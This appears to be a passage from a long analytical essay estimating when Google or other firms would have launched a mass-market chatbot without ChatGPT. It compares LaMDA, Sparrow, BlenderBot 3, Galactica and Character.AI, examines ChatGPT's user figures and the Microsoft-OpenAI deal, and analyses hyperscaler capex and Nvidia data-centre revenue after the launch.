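Reputation was the broadest worry. Some employees remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had goaded into praising Hitler in 2016. Google had since been through the Lemoine affair and a public dispute with Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher who said the company had fired her over a paper on the risks of language models. The worry was more likely to grow than to fade in late 2022, because Meta's withdrawal of Galactica that November gave nervous executives a fresh example.

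Engineering could more easily satisfy the AI principles. Google had adopted them in 2018, after employees protested against a military contract, and they required it to build and test its systems for safety. LaMDA's safety had improved with a very small amount of human-rated data, and better training methods were already in use elsewhere. A chatbot that Google rejected in 2020 might therefore have passed in 2023. However, the principles did not specify how safe a system had to be, so executives could apply them more or less strictly depending on their other worries.

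Search advertising was a harder obstacle. It brought in most of the nearly $283 billion that Google's parent company, Alphabet, earned in 2022. According to the summary in Hindustan Times' *Google built ChatGPT-style chatbot before OpenAI, didn't release it because* (2026), Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, has said that the internal chatbot "didn't always get things right from the search perspective" and had safety problems. LaMDA had little to offer as a replacement for search while it was less reliable than search, but making it more reliable would have increased the threat to advertising.

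Publishers were a smaller problem. A program that condenses many websites into one paragraph can reduce visits to those sites, and Google was already in long disputes with news companies. Links to sources partly address this concern, and it applies more to summaries inside search results than to a separate chatbot.

Google's behaviour in early 2023 is the best evidence of which worries had held its chatbot back. It announced Bard in February although the underlying programs still invented facts, and its own preview contained errors. The company told the Journal that it wanted to let testers use Bard, even if it wasn't perfect, because there was so much excitement. LaMDA had not become trustworthy in the ten weeks since ChatGPT's launch, but waiting had become riskier because users and investors could now turn to a rival. Without a rival's launch, safety and accuracy would have improved gradually,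 but Google would have had little reason to stop fearing for its search business and reputation.

### DeepMind's Sparrow

DeepMind, the London laboratory owned by Alphabet, had a chatbot closer to ChatGPT in design. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) presented this chatbot, Sparrow, that September in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*. They used RLHF to train it from Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Raters chose the best replies and also tried to make Sparrow break one of 23 rules, such as the rule against threatening statements. The researchers trained a separate reward model on the violations.

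Sparrow could also search Google and show its evidence. That evidence supported its answers to factual questions 78% of the time, and people trying to make it break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. These results suggest that Alphabet had the main ingredients of a useful assistant two months before ChatGPT. But the researchers wrote that their rules would "require substantial expansion and refinement before real-world usage", which suggests that they did not expect to release a product within weeks.

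Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive and a co-author of the paper, said in an interview for Time's *DeepMind’s CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He’s Urging Caution* (2023) that DeepMind was considering a "private beta" of Sparrow some time in 2023, as quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *DeepMind's Sparrow vs OpenAI's ChatGPT*. The Independent reported that he also warned about the dangers of powerful AI in the interview.

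The interview came out on 12 January 2023, six weeks after ChatGPT's launch, so it cannot establish what DeepMind had planned in November. By 6 February, DeepMind was working on a competitor to ChatGPT, according to *Deepmind founder Demis Hassabis* (Fulterer, 2023). Even if the private beta was an older idea, DeepMind was only "considering" it, and a private beta admits only invited testers. Sparrow is good evidence that DeepMind could build a chatbot, but poor evidence of when it would have released one.

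DeepMind may also have needed permission that Google was unwilling to give. In August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, a former DeepMind engineer, wrote on X that the laboratory had built a product much like ChatGPT, first called LMChat, a year before OpenAI did. By his account, Google was too nervous to release it and barred DeepMind from launching anything that might disrupt Google's business. Two Chinese articles reported the post: IT之家's *谷歌曾比ChatGPT早一年做出AI聊天机器人？* (2026) and Jay's *赛博义父Tibo爆料* (2026). Jay's article adds that Sottiaux had been on the team.

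Sottiaux now works for OpenAI, which benefits from stories about Google's timidity, and he was recalling events from almost five years earlier. But his description of Google's motives fits the Journal's account of LaMDA, which came from different people and a different part of the company. LMChat may have been a predecessor of Sparrow, though neither article connects them. If such a ban existed, DeepMind could not have launched a mass product before Google's leaders changed their policy, and Sparrow should not count as an independent chance of an early release.

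### What Pichai and Suleyman remember

Of the people who could have decided when Google launched a chatbot, only Pichai has publicly estimated when it would have done so. At a conference in October 2025, he said that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line", according to NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*. He added that the chatbot still had many problems and was not yet good enough for people to accept from Google. City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round* reported his view, from the same talk, that Google faced a greater reputational risk than OpenAI.

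His estimate deserves some weight because he knew the plans and took part in the decisions. Google had also begun to let people into the Test Kitchen, and Elizabeth Reid, its vice-president of search, told the Journal that staff had been demonstrating search products with AI-written answers internally since early 2022.

But if "a few months" means three or four, Google would have launched in March 2023 without ChatGPT, the same month it opened Bard under heavy pressure from ChatGPT and Microsoft. The pressure, including the internal "code red", would then have had almost no effect on Google's schedule. Pichai also recalled being excited by ChatGPT because he "knew the window had shifted", which implies that the launch made possible something that had been difficult before. He was speaking three years later, to a host who had just reminded the audience that OpenAI overtook Google, so he had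 reason to understate how long Google would otherwise have taken.

He may also have been speaking loosely. "Launched" could mean a broader Test Kitchen, and "a different world" could mean one where Google was willing to take more risk. A limited release in the first half of 2023 fits his words and Google's record much better than a free chatbot for everyone.

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who later worked at Google, described the company's split over LaMDA in ITPro's *‘LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT’*. Roughly half the staff saw it as the future of search, while the rest thought it would never be safe, would always make things up and would damage the search business. He recalled that the company was stuck and "couldn't ship it."

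Suleyman supports the Journal's sources on the disagreement, but he knows less about the end of 2022. ITPro placed him at Google when ChatGPT launched, but also reported that he had co-founded Inflection AI, a rival chatbot company, several months earlier. His first-hand knowledge therefore probably stops well before November. By the time he gave this account, he had also become head of AI at Microsoft, Google's competitor. He was generous to LaMDA in comparing it with ChatGPT, given its weaker training as an assistant. His account doesn't rule out a change of policy in the second half of 2022, but he gave no sign that one was coming.

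### A date for a demo and a date for a mass launch

Google's past pace offers a rough check on Pichai's figure of a few months. Google showed LaMDA on stage nearly 16 months after announcing Meena, and let the first users into the Test Kitchen 15 months after that. If moving from guided demos to an open chatbot had taken as long, the chatbot would have arrived around December 2023, a year after ChatGPT. Two intervals are far too few for a forecast, and competition or better models could have shortened the third, but the first two give an idea of how quickly Google moved without pressure from a rival.

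Google could have released a limited demo with free conversation fairly soon, and three to nine months after 30 November 2022 is a reasonable range. It might have added one to the Test Kitchen app in early 2023 or announced it at its annual conference in May. The app reached its first users three months after it was announced in 2022, so on a similar schedule a demo announced in May 2023 would have reached users in August.

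A mass launch would have required Google to allow free conversation on any subject, with no waiting list, under its own name and at the risk of losing searches. Even Bard began with a waiting list in two countries, when Google had strong reasons to hurry. If Pichai's account is right and Google had skipped its usual limited stage, the earliest plausible date for a mass launch without pressure from ChatGPT is about May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's actual release. Around the end of 2023 seems more likely, but concern about search advertising could easily have delayed the launch until late 2024. The estimated range is therefore six months to two years after ChatGPT's release, with a central estimate of about one year.

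The launch delay, D, would have ended only with the mass launch. Counting a private beta or a demo about dogs as Google's launch would make D look months shorter than it would probably have been. A demo might still have shortened the delay indirectly, if users had shared striking conversations and shown Google's managers that people wanted more.

All these dates assume that Google faced no popular rival in the meantime. If OpenAI had released its chatbot with GPT-4 in March 2023, or Microsoft had put one in Bing, Google would have faced much the same pressure a few months later. Google's slow timetable matters mainly in the scenario where one of OpenAI's rivals launches first, and only if Microsoft releases nothing either.

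## Chatbots already public before ChatGPT and why they did not cause a rush

A chatbot from Google, Anthropic or Microsoft would have ended the launch delay only if many people had taken to it. Four earlier systems give some idea of how likely that was. By November 2022, people could chat with Meta's BlenderBot 3 or a character on Character.AI, ask Meta's Galactica scientific questions, or try OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models on its Playground test page. None of these set off an industry-wide rush. They are the nearest thing to a natural experiment on ChatGPT, though each differed from it in several ways at once.

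### BlenderBot 3 and its first headlines

Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States on 5 August 2022, on a free web page. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a model with 175 billion parameters, as many as GPT-3. For each message, the model first decided whether to search the web. If so, it wrote a query, picked out a useful passage and based its reply on that. It also kept notes on what the user had told it.

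The researchers compared BlenderBot's answers to questions about the news with those of text-davinci-002, the GPT-3.5 model then on sale. Judges found BlenderBot's answers more current 82% of the time, unsurprisingly, since only BlenderBot could search. They found OpenAI's model more sensible 57% of the time. BlenderBot did worse when crowd workers asked it to help with a task, and they rated 64.8% of its replies as good.

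BlenderBot also avoided difficult subjects clumsily. A separate program checked both sides of the conversation, and if it flagged a message, BlenderBot abruptly changed the subject. Meta AI acknowledged in its announcement, *BlenderBot 3* (2022), that this could make the chatbot seem off-topic and less engaging.

The filter didn't catch everything, and three days after the launch, *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* (Hearing, 2022) reported that the chatbot had made antisemitic remarks and questioned whether Joe Biden was president. Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's fundamental AI research, responded that users had flagged only 0.11% of replies as inappropriate. That figure came from 260,000 messages, so fewer than 300 flagged replies were enough to produce bad headlines.

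Meta had collected 70,000 conversations by 8 August. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) reports 227,637 up to 17 November. If the two counts are comparable, use fell from about 17,500 conversations a day in the first four days to about 1,600 a day afterward. The later count leaves out people who declined to share their chats, but sharing was the default, so this probably doesn't explain a fall of about 90%. People came out of curiosity, and most seem to have had little reason to return.

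### Galactica and Character.AI

Galactica had a much narrower purpose. In *Galactica*, Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) trained a 120-billion-parameter model on 106 billion tokens, mostly from scientific papers. The model reproduced technical equations correctly 68.2% of the time, compared with 49.0% for the latest GPT-3. Meta put a demo online on 15 November 2022 and promoted it as a way to summarize research, solve mathematical problems and write encyclopedia articles.

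Vice's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI For Science Because It's Broken and Terrible* reported that Galactica invented references, sometimes attributing nonexistent papers to real researchers. Because of its filters, Galactica returned nothing for "queer theory", "racism" or "AIDS". Meta took the demo down on 17 November. A year later, in VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023), Pineau blamed the gap between what people expected and "where the research was". Pineau added that Meta had meant Galactica as a research project, but that people judged it as a product for writing their papers.

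Galactica was public for only three days, which is too short to fully test whether people wanted a chatbot. It is more useful for comparing which errors people would forgive. ChatGPT also invented facts, and OpenAI listed "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers" first among its limitations. But OpenAI had not presented ChatGPT as a scientific authority, and people could use it for tasks such as writing a birthday poem, where a factual error does much less harm than a false reference does in a literature review.

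Character.AI avoided the problem by telling users that everything its characters said was made up. Its founders, who had left Google to release such a product, opened the test version to the public in September 2022. Registered users talked to imitations of Elon Musk or Sherlock Holmes or created their own characters. Text adventure games were among the favourites, and some of the most popular characters spoke only Chinese.

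The Spokesman-Review reported hundreds of thousands of "user interactions" in Character.AI's first three weeks. If an interaction is a single message, this could mean only tens of thousands of conversations. Even so, Character.AI was not a flop. Early users on Reddit rated it far above Replika, an established companion app, and it had been open for less than three months when ChatGPT arrived, so it might have kept growing. But even if millions of people had enjoyed it, a product built around fictional characters would have given companies less reason to rethink their own software than ChatGPT did.

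### Why the API was a poor test

OpenAI's API is usually cited as evidence that the technology alone was not enough to cause a rush. *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023) quotes Jan Leike, then head of the company's alignment team, as saying that the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year when ChatGPT launched. John Schulman, who worked on ChatGPT, added that its raw ability on standard benchmarks was not substantially different from that of the earlier models. Yet those models had attracted mainly programmers and enthusiasts.

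One reason is that OpenAI did not let its customers build open-ended chatbots. In *Is it allowed if I use the API*, a thread on the company's developer forum, a user who asked about open-ended conversational AI was told it was not allowed because people might become attached to the chatbot, misuse it or rely on it for medical or legal advice. *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, another thread, also listed racist language and the encouragement of self-harm as dangers.

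OpenAI enforced such rules. The game designer Jason Rohrer had used GPT-3 to build a friendly chatbot called Samantha and let other people create their own versions. One man made a close imitation of his dead fiancée. According to NDTV, OpenAI told Rohrer to limit the project or close it, and to add an automatic monitoring tool. Rohrer refused the tool, and OpenAI cut off access.

OpenAI removed the API's waiting list in November 2021 but still reviewed applications before they went live, according to AIwire's *OpenAI GPT-3 Waiting List Dropped as GPT-3 Is Fully Released* (2021), so developers still could not release chatbots without its approval. OpenAI ended the approval requirement on 25 October 2022 and the requirement to register applications on 9 November, according to the change log in its *Usage policies*. ChatGPT came out three weeks after the second change.

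Altman has since said that OpenAI kept trying to persuade customers to build a chat product and that nobody quite did. OpenAI's own rules were probably a major reason. The forum threads are undated, so the ban may have loosened somewhat during 2022, but few investors would have funded a general chatbot that OpenAI could refuse or shut down. The API's history therefore shows that people did not rush to use a paid tool for developers, but it is much weaker evidence of whether they would have used a free chatbot from an outside company.

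The Playground was open to individuals, but they typed text into a box and the model continued it. To have a dialogue, they had to set it up themselves, and they had to pay once their free credit ran out. The table compares the Playground with the other systems.

| System | Price and sign-up | Main uses | Dialogue | Sensitive requests | Early use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 in the API and Playground (OpenAI, 2022) | $0.02 per 1,000 tokens, with an account | Almost any writing task | Users set it up themselves | Filters and rules for developers | Mostly developers |
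| BlenderBot 3 (Meta, August 2022) | Free for US adults who accepted the terms | Small talk and topical questions | Fluent, but weak at tasks | Changed the subject | 227,637 shared conversations in 15 weeks |
| Character.AI (start-up, September 2022) | Free, with registration | Role play and games | Lively and in character | Some restraint, plus a warning | Hundreds of thousands of interactions in three weeks |
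| Galactica (Meta, November 2022) | Free demo | Scientific questions and writing | Not its purpose | Returned nothing on some topics | Withdrawn after three days |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI, November 2022) | Free, with an account | Almost any writing task, and code | Handled follow-up questions | Explained its refusal | A million sign-ups in five days |

ChatGPT was the only one of these chatbots to combine a free chat page with a strong general model. How well known the company was seems to have mattered less. Meta was far better known than OpenAI, and its fame may even have hurt its chatbot, because journalists were quick to test anything from Facebook's owner for offensive replies.

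### The interface or the training

People who have argued over ChatGPT's success since early 2023 mostly agree on these facts but disagree about which difference caused that success. Some credit the free chat page, while others credit RLHF and the better dialogue that came with it.

Both sides cite two models that OpenAI sold before the launch, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes FeedME, the method OpenAI used to train text-davinci-002. The model learned to imitate answers written by people and model-generated answers that raters had scored seven out of seven, so it saw only good examples. OpenAI trained text-davinci-003 with RLHF proper, which scores the model's own answers, so the model could also learn from its poor ones.

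Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* compared the new model with an older one. Testers asked each model to classify 250 restaurant and shop reviews as positive, negative or neutral. With four worked examples in the prompt, the older model was slightly more accurate, at 91.6% against 87.2%. Without examples, the newer model's accuracy was more than 30% higher than the older model's, and about equal to what the older model achieved with examples. The newer model could also write a rhyming poem, which the older one largely failed to do, but its summaries were about 65% longer.

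Scale had supplied the human feedback for the newer model, so it had an interest in finding an improvement. The pattern is still believable because it includes unfavorable results. RLHF added little for experts who knew how to write a prompt with examples, but it helped much more with plain requests, which is how most of the public would use a chatbot.

Both models ran in the same API, so comparing them can indicate roughly what the change in training did, although OpenAI may also have trained them on different data. The comparison doesn't measure how much the chat page added. To test that, OpenAI would have had to put text-davinci-002 behind a free chat page, or leave text-davinci-003 in the API for months without releasing ChatGPT. It released ChatGPT two days after text-davinci-003.

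Those who credit the interface argue that a GPT-3.5 model trained only to imitate good conversations would have impressed people nearly as much. They say the public had not noticed how much language models had improved since 2020, and any free, easy-to-use demonstration would have revealed it. Schulman's remark about benchmarks and Leike's description of ChatGPT as "not a fundamentally more capable model" support this view.

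BlenderBot is the best evidence that a free chat page was not enough to cause a rush, since it had one and still lost most of its users. RLHF also addressed the fault that had embarrassed earlier chatbots. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that ChatGPT had learned to refuse many requests from people's ratings. Even the phrase "As a language model trained by OpenAI" appeared because raters preferred answers that included it, not because anyone wrote it in. A chatbot that declined politely could continue the conversation, whereas BlenderBot derailed it.

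But BlenderBot is weak evidence for the importance of RLHF in particular, because its underlying model was also much weaker than GPT-3.5. Liam Fedus, another of ChatGPT's makers, also credits the added conversational data with "a big positive impact", and OpenAI used that data partly to train the model by imitation, before reinforcement learning began.

The most likely explanation is that a strong model and a free chat page were both necessary, and that RLHF made success more likely and longer-lasting. A version trained by imitation alone would probably still have drawn millions of people, though it would have given more embarrassing replies and perhaps had fewer return visits. Among possible rivals, Anthropic and DeepMind had already used RLHF, so they had all the technical ingredients. Google's LaMDA lacked it, so a free LaMDA page in early 2023 would have been a less certain hit than the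 model's size and Google's name suggest.

### How popular ChatGPT became

Before the release, some OpenAI employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to a press account that Willison (2023) quotes. ChatGPT passed one million users in five days. The second figure is better sourced, since OpenAI's leaders announced it at the time.

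Later figures conflict. *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race* (Roose, 2023) cites two people with knowledge of the numbers, who said the chatbot had more than 30 million users and about five million visits a day by early February. Instagram took nearly a year to reach 10 million users. *The AI Era Begins Right Now* (Forbes, 2023) estimated "5 million-plus", apparently some weeks earlier.

The much more famous figure of 100 million monthly users in January 2023 comes from a note by the bank UBS, which relied on estimates from Similarweb, a company that measures web traffic from outside. Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, a short commentary on Roose's column, considered the 30 million figure more reliable because Similarweb bases its estimates partly on data from browser extensions. Many later accounts, including the timeline in The Pragmatic Engineer's *Inside OpenAI*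 (2023), still treat the higher number as settled.

The two sets of figures are hard to reconcile. UBS's note gave an average of about 13 million different visitors a day in January, but Roose's sources counted only five million visits a day. There should be at least as many visits as visitors. Similarweb may have included people who opened the page but never used the chatbot, perhaps because it was full, or it may simply have overestimated. For January 2023, 30 million is the safer number. The doubt mattered little by 6 November 2023, when Altman announced 100 million weekly users.

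Even by the lower figures, ChatGPT was used far more than its predecessors. Its five million visits a day were almost 300 times BlenderBot's 17,500 conversations a day in its first days. ChatGPT had grown to that level over two months, whereas BlenderBot's use fell after the first few days. A rival could have started a rush with fewer than 30 million users, but it would have needed far more than any earlier chatbot had.

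### Perplexity and YouChat

Two search companies released chatbots in the weeks after ChatGPT came out. Perplexity, a start-up founded in August 2022, launched its answer engine on 7 December. It searched the web and used one of OpenAI's models to write a short answer with links. You.com, a small search engine, followed with YouChat on 23 December.

Perplexity had almost certainly begun work on its search service before 30 November, since a week is very little time to build and test one, though it may have hurried the release. YouChat is harder to judge. OpenAI had needed only thirteen days to put its finished chatbot online, and You.com, which already offered an AI writing tool, could have built much of YouChat in 23 days. The dates fit an older plan, a quick reaction to ChatGPT, or an older plan that ChatGPT brought forward.

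Neither was likely to become the mass product, because both companies were small and offered their chatbots as a way to search, where people are less forgiving of mistakes. Agarwal told Heaven that a single false statement became a serious problem for Google and Microsoft because people expected a search engine to be right. Perplexity's short answers with links dealt with that problem better than ChatGPT did, but they gave people less to play with and fewer striking screenshots to share. Schulman remembered Twitter filling up with screenshots of ChatGPT in the days after its release.

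A different outsider might have succeeded. From the end of November, any developer could pay to use text-davinci-003, and OpenAI no longer required approval in advance. Someone could have put it behind a free chat page within weeks. The main obstacle was money. At $0.02 per 1,000 tokens, a conversation of 2,000 tokens cost four cents, so a million conversations a day would have cost $40,000 a day. A start-up could have paid that for a short time, and a sudden success would have attracted investors. OpenAI would also have seen what to build, and it already had such a chatbot.

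### The chance that a launch becomes a hit

Of the four earlier systems and ChatGPT, only ChatGPT was a hit, but this 20% success rate is too crude to apply to every later launch. Galactica was for scientists and closed after three days, and the API was never a consumer product. Of the earlier systems, only BlenderBot and Character.AI were open chatbots for the general public, and neither ran on a model as useful as GPT-3.5.

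The chance of a rush therefore depends heavily on what a company would have released. An estimate of 70% to 80% seems reasonable for a free, general assistant that was open to everyone and used a model at least as good as GPT-3.5. OpenAI's chatbot with GPT-4 would have fitted that description if the company had kept it free. A similar assistant from a little-known company, such as the Claude that Anthropic withheld, might have had about an even chance, since it would have started with less publicity and computing power. The chance for a waiting-list demo or a chatbot with a few fixed activities was probably less than 10%. These estimates are judgements from a handful of cases, and the first rests largely on a single success.

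Even the companies building chatbots could not have predicted ChatGPT's success with much confidence. Fedus thought the odds were against it because so many general chatbots had failed, although a private test had given the team some confidence. Heaven also quotes Leike as saying, three months after the launch, that the team still did not understand why it had spread so fast. A rival with the right product might therefore have released it quietly, late or only to a few people.

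A failed launch could also have lengthened the wait by making the company behind it more cautious. When Meta released its next language model, Llama, in February 2023, researchers had to apply for access. VentureBeat reported that Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, explained the restriction by saying people had thrown "vitriol at our face" after Galactica. Meta was still this cautious nearly three months after ChatGPT's launch, even though the response to ChatGPT had shown how forgiving the public could be.

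## Investment before and after the launch

Investors were already putting large sums into AI writing and image tools before ChatGPT launched. On 17 October 2022 Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, announced a $101 million funding round. The next day Jasper, which used OpenAI's models to write marketing copy, announced that it had raised $125 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion.

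Together the two rounds came to less than 5% of the money that went into generative AI (software that produces text, images and other content) that year, so they are better evidence of investors' mood than of a boom. That mood still matters because rising interest rates were making money scarcer for most start-ups. Venture funding for generative AI would probably have grown in 2023 even without ChatGPT, though how much depends heavily on one deal, Microsoft's investment in OpenAI.

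### How much of the Microsoft deal came first

Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz's (2026) coverage of the trial of Musk's lawsuit. ChatGPT's launch can't explain the whole sum, because the first two investments came before it. Microsoft announced the third less than two months after the launch.

Microsoft and OpenAI were negotiating before the launch. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly in advanced talks to raise funding from Microsoft* (2022) appeared on 21 October, almost six weeks before ChatGPT, when the amount was still unclear. The original report, The Information's *OpenAI, Valued at Nearly $20 Billion, in Advanced Talks with Microsoft*, described OpenAI's text and image tools as already "a mainstream hit". It suggested that a deal could help Microsoft sell more of its cloud service, Azure, and keep OpenAI's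 business away from Amazon and Google.

In January, Semafor's *Microsoft eyes $10 billion bet on ChatGPT* (2023) described a possible $10 billion investment as part of a round that would value OpenAI at $29 billion, including the new money. Documents sent to prospective investors in the preceding weeks gave the end of 2022 as the target closing date. Fortune (2023) added that the talks had lasted for months and that Microsoft would pay over several years. Lawyers and bankers could hardly have designed such a complicated deal in the month between ChatGPT's launch and the planned closing date.

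Microsoft had a motive to invest even earlier. In an April 2022 email, chief executive Satya Nadella worried that Microsoft would become "the next IBM" while OpenAI became the next Microsoft, according to *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM’* (2026), a report from the trial. Microsoft planning documents from early 2023 targeted a $92 billion return on its OpenAI investments, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026), but because they were written after the launch, they don't show what Microsoft would have paid in November 2022.

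ChatGPT may well have raised the price of investing in OpenAI. A sale of existing shares in 2021 had implied a valuation of nearly $20 billion. Musk complained to Altman about a valuation of that size in a text message, which is among the trial exhibits collected by Tech Emails. According to The Next Web, Musk discovered the Microsoft investment about three months before 18 February 2023, which would be mid-November 2022.

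At a valuation of $29 billion, Microsoft's $10 billion was about 34% of the company, and the same share would have cost about $7 billion at the older valuation. This comparison is rough because Microsoft was buying a claim on future profits rather than ordinary shares. GPT-4, which Microsoft had seen in the summer, might also have raised the price even without ChatGPT. OpenAI would probably have received at least $7 billion of the $10 billion anyway, within a few months of when it did.

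### Venture funding and a few very large deals

Financial Advisor reported that PitchBook, which tracks private investment, counted just over $5 billion invested in generative AI start-ups in 2022 and more than $21 billion in the first nine months of 2023. At an annual rate, funding had grown more than fivefold.

Microsoft's $10 billion accounts for almost half of the 2023 figure, if PitchBook counted it in full. The remaining $11 billion or so equals an annual rate of about $15 billion, nearly three times the 2022 total. Amazon agreed in September 2023 to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. If that is also in the count, all the other start-ups together raised about $7 billion in nine months, an annual rate of less than double the 2022 total. The 2023 rate is more than five times the 2022 total when both deals are included.

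Starting from 2022 makes the jump look larger. PYMNTS's *Big Tech AI Spending Outweighs VC Investments* reported that the Microsoft deal and Google's and Amazon's investments in Anthropic had helped lift spending on AI companies to almost three times the record of $11 billion set in 2021. The two counts may cover different companies, but if they are at all comparable, 2022 was a poor year and part of the growth in 2023 was a recovery.

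Leaving out the largest deals gives a better picture of ordinary investors, but those deals matter most for later AI systems. They funded computing power for the few laboratories that train the most capable models, while much of the other money went to companies building products on those models. Some of the funding in the large deals was not cash, since Microsoft's earlier backing of OpenAI had included Azure credits. Microsoft would have made most of its investment without ChatGPT. It is less certain that Amazon and Google would have invested, because both had good reason to respond to Microsoft by backing a laboratory of their own, and ChatGPT's success made this look urgent.

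### Data centres and chips

Even the largest of these deals is small next to the capex of the hyperscalers, the few companies that run the biggest cloud data centres. Amazon, Google and Microsoft together spent $68 billion in 2018 and almost $73.5 billion in 2019, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2020), one of the analyst Charles Fitzgerald's yearly tallies. The total rose by 32% to almost $97 billion in 2020 (Platformonomics, 2021) and by 28% to over $124 billion in 2021 (Platformonomics, 2022). Spending then levelled off at about $127 billion in 2022, and Platformonomics (2024) reports the same total for 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's launch.

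The later totals include Meta, which spent $28 billion in 2023. Platformonomics (2025) put the four companies' combined spending at $251 billion for 2024, up 62%, and its *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* put it at more than $416 billion for 2025. The companies expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

Quarterly figures show more precisely when the rise happened. The table compares the four companies' capex with Nvidia's revenue from data-centre products, most of which are AI chips. Nvidia's quarters end about a month after the calendar quarters shown. Figures marked "about" are calculated from growth rates that the companies or analysts gave.

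| Quarter | Capex of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft ($ billion) | Nvidia's data-centre revenue ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2022 | | 3.6 |
| Q1 2023 | | about 4.3 |
| Q2 2023 | | 10.3 |
| Q3 2023 | 37.0 | about 14.5 |
| Q4 2023 | | 18.4 |
| Q3 2024 | 58.9 | about 31 |
| Q4 2024 | | 35.6 |
| Q3 2025 | about 114 | about 51 |
| Q1 2026 | over 130 | |
| Q2 2026 | about 172 | |
| Q3 2026 | over 210 | 107.6 |

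The capex figures for 2023 and 2024 are from S&P Global (2024), the figure for the first quarter of 2026 is from Fortune reporter Goldman (2026), and the rest are from Fitzgerald. These sources treat leased equipment differently, but the resulting differences are small compared with the growth in capex.

Nvidia's sales changed first. In the quarter that included ChatGPT's launch, its data-centre revenue was 6% lower than in the previous quarter, according to results reprinted by Guru3D, and its total revenue was 21% lower than a year earlier (Nvidia, 2023). Data-centre revenue jumped by 141% in the quarter to 30 July 2023 (Nvidia, 2023). By January 2024 it was five times its launch-quarter level, a yearly increase of 409% (Nvidia, 2024), and a year later it had nearly doubled again (Nvidia, 2025). In the latest quarter, to 25 October 2026, it was about 30 times its launch-quarter level.

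### The gap between deciding and spending

Capex lags behind the decisions that lead to it. To build a data centre, a company has to find land and electricity, put up the building and wait for chips that take months to make, and it pays much of the money only as these things arrive. Microsoft spent less than it had expected at the end of 2023 because a delivery slipped into the next quarter. In October 2026 it cut its spending forecast for the year by $5 billion, again because of late deliveries.

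The jump in Nvidia's sales therefore probably reflects orders placed in the winter and early spring of 2023. That timing is consistent with a reaction to ChatGPT, GPT-4 or the new H100 chip. Some of the demand predated ChatGPT. Platformonomics noted that Microsoft was reputedly Nvidia's largest customer as early as the fourth quarter of 2022, and most of the chips then on their way to Microsoft must have been ordered before ChatGPT's launch on 30 November.

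The companies also increased their spending at very different rates. Microsoft raised its capex by 45% in 2023. Its capex had held steady at 13% to 14% of revenue for years, then rose by about four percentage points. Platformonomics estimated from this rise that AI accounted for roughly $9 billion of extra spending. That estimate is too low because Microsoft was also renting chips from smaller cloud companies, and rent counts as an operating expense rather than capex.

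Google's capital spending grew by 2% in 2023, despite the "code red" over ChatGPT. In October 2023, Platformonomics (2023) still reported no sign that Google was buying more AI chips. More than a third of the year's spending then came in the last quarter, and S&P Global quoted Google's finance chief, Ruth Porat, attributing the increase to the prospects for AI. Google's spending did not speed up substantially until more than a year after ChatGPT's launch.

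Amazon and Meta both cut their capex in 2023. Amazon's total is a poor guide to its AI investment, because the company was still cutting back after overbuilding its warehouses during the pandemic. Its finance chief expected lower spending on warehouses and transport, partly offset by more on cloud infrastructure, including for generative AI (S&P Global, 2023). But Amazon's cloud division, AWS, also spent 10% less, its first decline ever. Meta's spending is even harder to reconcile with the view that the boom began with ChatGPT. Meta told investors in October 2022 that AI was driving a large increase in its capital spending, but it spent less after ChatGPT came out.

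The timing is clearer when Amazon's retail business is left out. By Platformonomics' yearly figures, AWS, Google and Microsoft together spent about $87 billion in 2022, $98 billion in 2023, $182 billion in 2024 and $306 billion in 2025. Spending grew 12% in the first year after ChatGPT's launch and 85% in the second. John Dinsdale of Synergy Research told CIO Dive that capex and new capacity had "ballooned" since the launch. That is true of the three years as a whole, but in 2023 only Microsoft spent much more than it had the year before.

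The delay makes it less likely that ChatGPT alone triggered the investment, but does not rule it out. By the time Google and Amazon committed the largest sums, they had also seen GPT-4, a year of paying customers and Microsoft's growing lead. If ChatGPT had appeared a few months later, they might have made the same decisions at nearly the same time.

### Projecting the old trend forward

An interrupted time series can turn such a record into an estimate. With enough quarters of data, one regression can fit the old trend and measure the departure from it:

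log Y(t) = a + b·t + c·After(t) + g·(t − T)·After(t) + error

Y(t) is capex in quarter t, and T is the date of the event. After(t) is 0 before T and 1 from then on. The old trend is a + b·t, c measures any sudden jump at the event, and g measures any lasting change in the growth rate.

Yearly totals are enough to show how it works. Capex at Amazon, Google and Microsoft grew from $73.5 billion in 2019 to $127 billion in 2022, which is 20% a year:

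(127 / 73.5)^(1/3) ≈ 1.20

If the three companies' spending had continued to grow at that rate, it would have reached $152 billion in 2023, $183 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025. They actually spent $127 billion, $212 billion and $344 billion. That was $25 billion below the trend in 2023, then $29 billion above it in 2024 and $125 billion above it in 2025. Over the three years, they spent about $128 billion more than the trend.

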